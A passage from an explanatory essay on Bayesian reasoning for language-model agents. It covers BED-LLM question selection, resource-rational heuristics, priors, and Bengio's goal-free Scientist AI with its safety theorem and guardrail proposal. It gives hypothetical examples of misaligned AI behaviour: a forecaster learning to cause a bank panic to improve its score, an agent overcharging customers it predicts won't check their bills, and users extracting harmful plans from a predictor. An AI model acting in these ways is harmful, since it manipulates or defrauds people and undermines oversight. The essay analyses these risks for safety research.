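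2. The model proposes a varied set of questions, looking for ones that divide the candidates fairly evenly.
3. The model estimates the probability of each reply to each question for every candidate, and the program calculates the expected information gain.
4. The program asks the question with the highest expected gain.
5. It records the reply and keeps the candidates that still fit for the next round.

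For N candidates θ₁ to θ_N, the expected information gain of a question x with reply y is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H\!\left[\frac1N\sum_{n}p(y\mid\theta_n,x)\right]-\frac1N\sum_{n}H\bigl[p(y\mid\theta_n,x)\bigr]$$

H is entropy. For a yes-or-no reply, it is 0 bits when the reply is certain and 1 bit when both replies are equally likely. The first term measures how uncertain the reply is now. The second measures how uncertain it would be, on average, if we knew the answer to the game.

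In the paper's example, the target is a man born in the twentieth century. The answer to whether he is European has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, which would fall to 0.17 if we knew who he was, so the question gains 0.80 bits. The answer to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has 0.89 bits of uncertainty, which would fall only to 0.88, for a gain of 0.01. The music question reveals almost nothing about his identity because its answer would be almost as hard to predict if we knew who he was.

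BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points across six models and three categories, compared with letting the model generate questions freely. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 100 targets per category.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks freely | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model reasons before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Program picks the most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
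| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM without discarding candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Discarding candidates mattered a great deal. GPT-4o often listed ones that contradicted earlier replies, and choosing questions to separate impossible candidates wastes turns.

BED-LLM chooses questions by a Bayesian formula, but its updates are cruder than Bayes' rule. Suppose two candidates start out equally probable, and the first reply has a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other. Bayes' rule would make the first candidate three times as probable as the second, but BED-LLM treats them as equally probable if both pass its threshold. Choudhury and colleagues accept this because exact updates would require far more calls to the model, and because the model's own prior was heavily overconfident in a few candidates.

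### Newer models without the program

Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM for the animal game and compared it with letting three open reasoning models choose their own questions. The models did about as well on their own, and better at some points in the game. The researchers conclude that strict programs like BED-LLM may no longer be necessary.

The prompt still prescribed most of the procedure, though. It told the model to list up to ten animals that fit the replies, propose up to ten questions, calculate the expected information gain of each and ask the best one. The experiment therefore shows that these models can carry out something like BED-LLM in their own reasoning, but not that they would choose good questions without those instructions. Animals were also GPT-4o's easiest category with BED-LLM, so the program may help more with harder ones.

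Giving up the program also makes oversight harder. In the free version, the model returned only its next question, with no probabilities to check. Filbry and colleagues favour a compromise in which a reasoning model does the updating with tools, while a lighter program stores the model's current beliefs. This would keep the beliefs consistent across conversations and let people inspect them.

### Good approximations and sensible shortcuts

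A common objection is that exact Bayesian inference is impossible for most real problems. Even choosing which evidence to gather soon becomes unmanageable. With ten possible queries and two possible replies to each, there are 20 query-reply pairs at each step and 160,000 possible sequences after four steps. Papamarkou and colleagues answer that a controller can limit its planning to one step ahead, or use a trained model to estimate each query's value.

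A controller that looks only one step ahead can miss good plans. In the code example, after one clean check, no single further check could change the decision, but two flags in a row would. If each check subtracted only 0.2 points, it would be worth running one more and, if that raised a flag, another. This plan gains about 0.3 points on average, but the controller would never start it. To judge an approximation, developers can measure how much such mistakes lower the score on problems small enough to solve exactly.

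The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths go further, arguing that limited reasoners should often use heuristics. Their view, called resource rationality, is that the best way to think is the one that gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort it takes. In "One and Done?", Edward Vul, Griffiths and two colleagues showed that someone who decides by drawing samples from a posterior may do best with very few, sometimes only one.

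Suppose one of two options has a 70% chance of being right. Someone who draws one sample from these probabilities and picks that option will be right 58% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Taking the majority of three samples raises this to 61%, and calculating the probabilities exactly and picking the more likely option raises it to 70%. If each extra sample must add at least 2 percentage points of accuracy to be worth drawing, two extra samples would need to add 4 points. They add only about 3, so one sample is the better choice.

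Resource rationality is a good reply to the view that every departure from Bayes' rule is a mistake. It still uses the posterior as the standard, because the samples approximate it, but the right amount of calculation depends on the stakes. Spending thousands of tokens to check a posterior would be wasteful for a film recommendation but worthwhile for a drug trial. Resource rationality doesn't explain every successful heuristic, however. When heuristic updates beat exact ones in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, it was probably because the models' stated probabilities were wrong, which more calculation would not have fixed.

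### Missing hypotheses and arbitrary priors

More calculation also doesn't help if the true explanation isn't among those considered. In another example from Papamarkou and colleagues, a controller investigates why a computer system failed. It considers a memory leak, a timing bug and a change in an outside service. If the real cause is a failing disk, the three probabilities will still add up to 1, and a few misleading messages could push one of them close to 1.

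Adding "something else" to the list of hypotheses helps only if the controller can estimate how probable each message would be if "something else" were true. BED-LLM instead asks for new candidate hypotheses every round, which departs from strict Bayesian updating. An agent therefore needs to notice when none of its hypotheses fits the evidence well, and training it to update correctly doesn't by itself teach it to do so.

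The choice of prior is often a smaller problem if there is plenty of evidence and the prior doesn't rule out the truth. The doctors with priors of 0.2 and 0.02 still gave very different probabilities after one positive test for infection, but after eight independent positive results both would be above 0.99. Many decisions, however, have to be made with less evidence than that. For routine tasks, Papamarkou and colleagues suggest starting from historical frequencies or experts' estimates, which the controller can correct as outcomes arrive.

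There are no such frequencies for theories about the world in general. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a prior that favours simple theories, halving the credence for each extra bit needed to write a theory down. A theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its credence, so the evidence must favour the longer theory by more than a thousand to one to make it the more probable. A theory's length depends on the language it is written in, and Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of language open.

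### A predictor without goals

The same paper supports Bayesian reasoning on safety grounds. Its lead author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants developers to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which estimates probabilities. The paper argues that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. A Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only answer questions.

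It would combine a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, with a second network, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. Averaging matters for safety because equally good theories may predict different risks. Suppose an action has a 40% chance of causing serious harm under one theory and no chance under an equally plausible one. The average is 20%, which is enough to block the action under any cautious limit. A system that settled on one theory might pick the one that predicts no harm and estimate the risk as zero. Bengio and colleagues want to use these averaged estimates as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems.

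*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a formal argument. Its predictor would learn to estimate whether claims are true, rather than to continue text as the author would. If a forum post exaggerates a medical risk, the training data would record that someone made the claim, and the predictor would separately estimate whether it is true. This addresses the problem that even an ideal text predictor will repeat the errors of the people it imitates. The paper lists requirements for the program that would convert ordinary text into such records, but does not supply the program.

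The design also forbids training signals that depend on what happens after people receive a prediction. A proper scoring rule alone doesn't prevent manipulation. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing if a forecaster publishes 50%, but publishing 95% would cause a panic and raise the chance to 95%. Both forecasts are calibrated once published, but the second has a better expected Brier score (0.0475 versus 0.25), so a forecaster trained on the score would learn to cause the panic. Training on past events avoids this incentive because no forecast can change them. Training on live events, as *FutureWorld* does, could create it if people acted on the forecasts.

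The central theorem limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\;\le\;C\times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is therefore at most R times C, so if R is one in a million and C is 100, it is at most one in 10,000. This bound is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on whether both numbers are small.

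Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan needed the guardrail to approve 50 dangerous steps, and it had an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance of it approving all 50 would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But errors in neural networks are often related, so a single flaw, such as underrating one kind of risk, could make the guardrail approve every step. Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards harmful consequences, so it does not directly favour such a flaw. That makes a small C plausible, but training could still favour the flaw by accident, and nobody has measured C in a real system.

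The theorem also measures safety against the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth, so even a perfect predictor will miss a danger that the data don't reveal. The paper acknowledges this limit, and it excludes deliberate misuse and agents built on top of the predictor from the guarantee.

The case for the Scientist AI's safety is theoretical for now. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI.

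### Good beliefs in the service of bad goals

An agent can have coherent, calibrated beliefs whatever its goals are. A company's agent might correctly estimate that a customer has a 90% chance of not checking a bill. It could use that estimate to send a reminder or to overcharge the customer, and better calibration would make either plan work better. Training toward Bayesian reasoning therefore increases the harm that an agent with bad goals can do, as other gains in capability do.

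Removing the goals from the predictor doesn't fully solve this, because a user can supply them. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI acknowledges that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, act on the answers and report back what happened. The paper proposes having the guardrail block dangerous questions and answers, backed by security measures and laws. The guardrail would also have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

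A controller of the kind Papamarkou and colleagues propose keeps its penalties and values separate from its beliefs, so people can read the penalty for overcharging a customer and raise it. But these settings govern only the controller's own choices. The language models it consults may have learned other preferences, which could influence the plans they suggest and the risks they mention.

An agent can be safer when it is uncertain about what its instructions mean. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old files, and the agent thinks there is a 90% chance the user means the temporary files and a 10% chance the user means the archive. If it deletes both, there is a 90% chance that it destroys an archive the user wanted to keep. An agent that weighs this risk will ask first, because a short question is much less trouble than a lost archive. But it will ask only if it already wants to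 avoid losing the archive, and Bayes' rule can't give it that preference.
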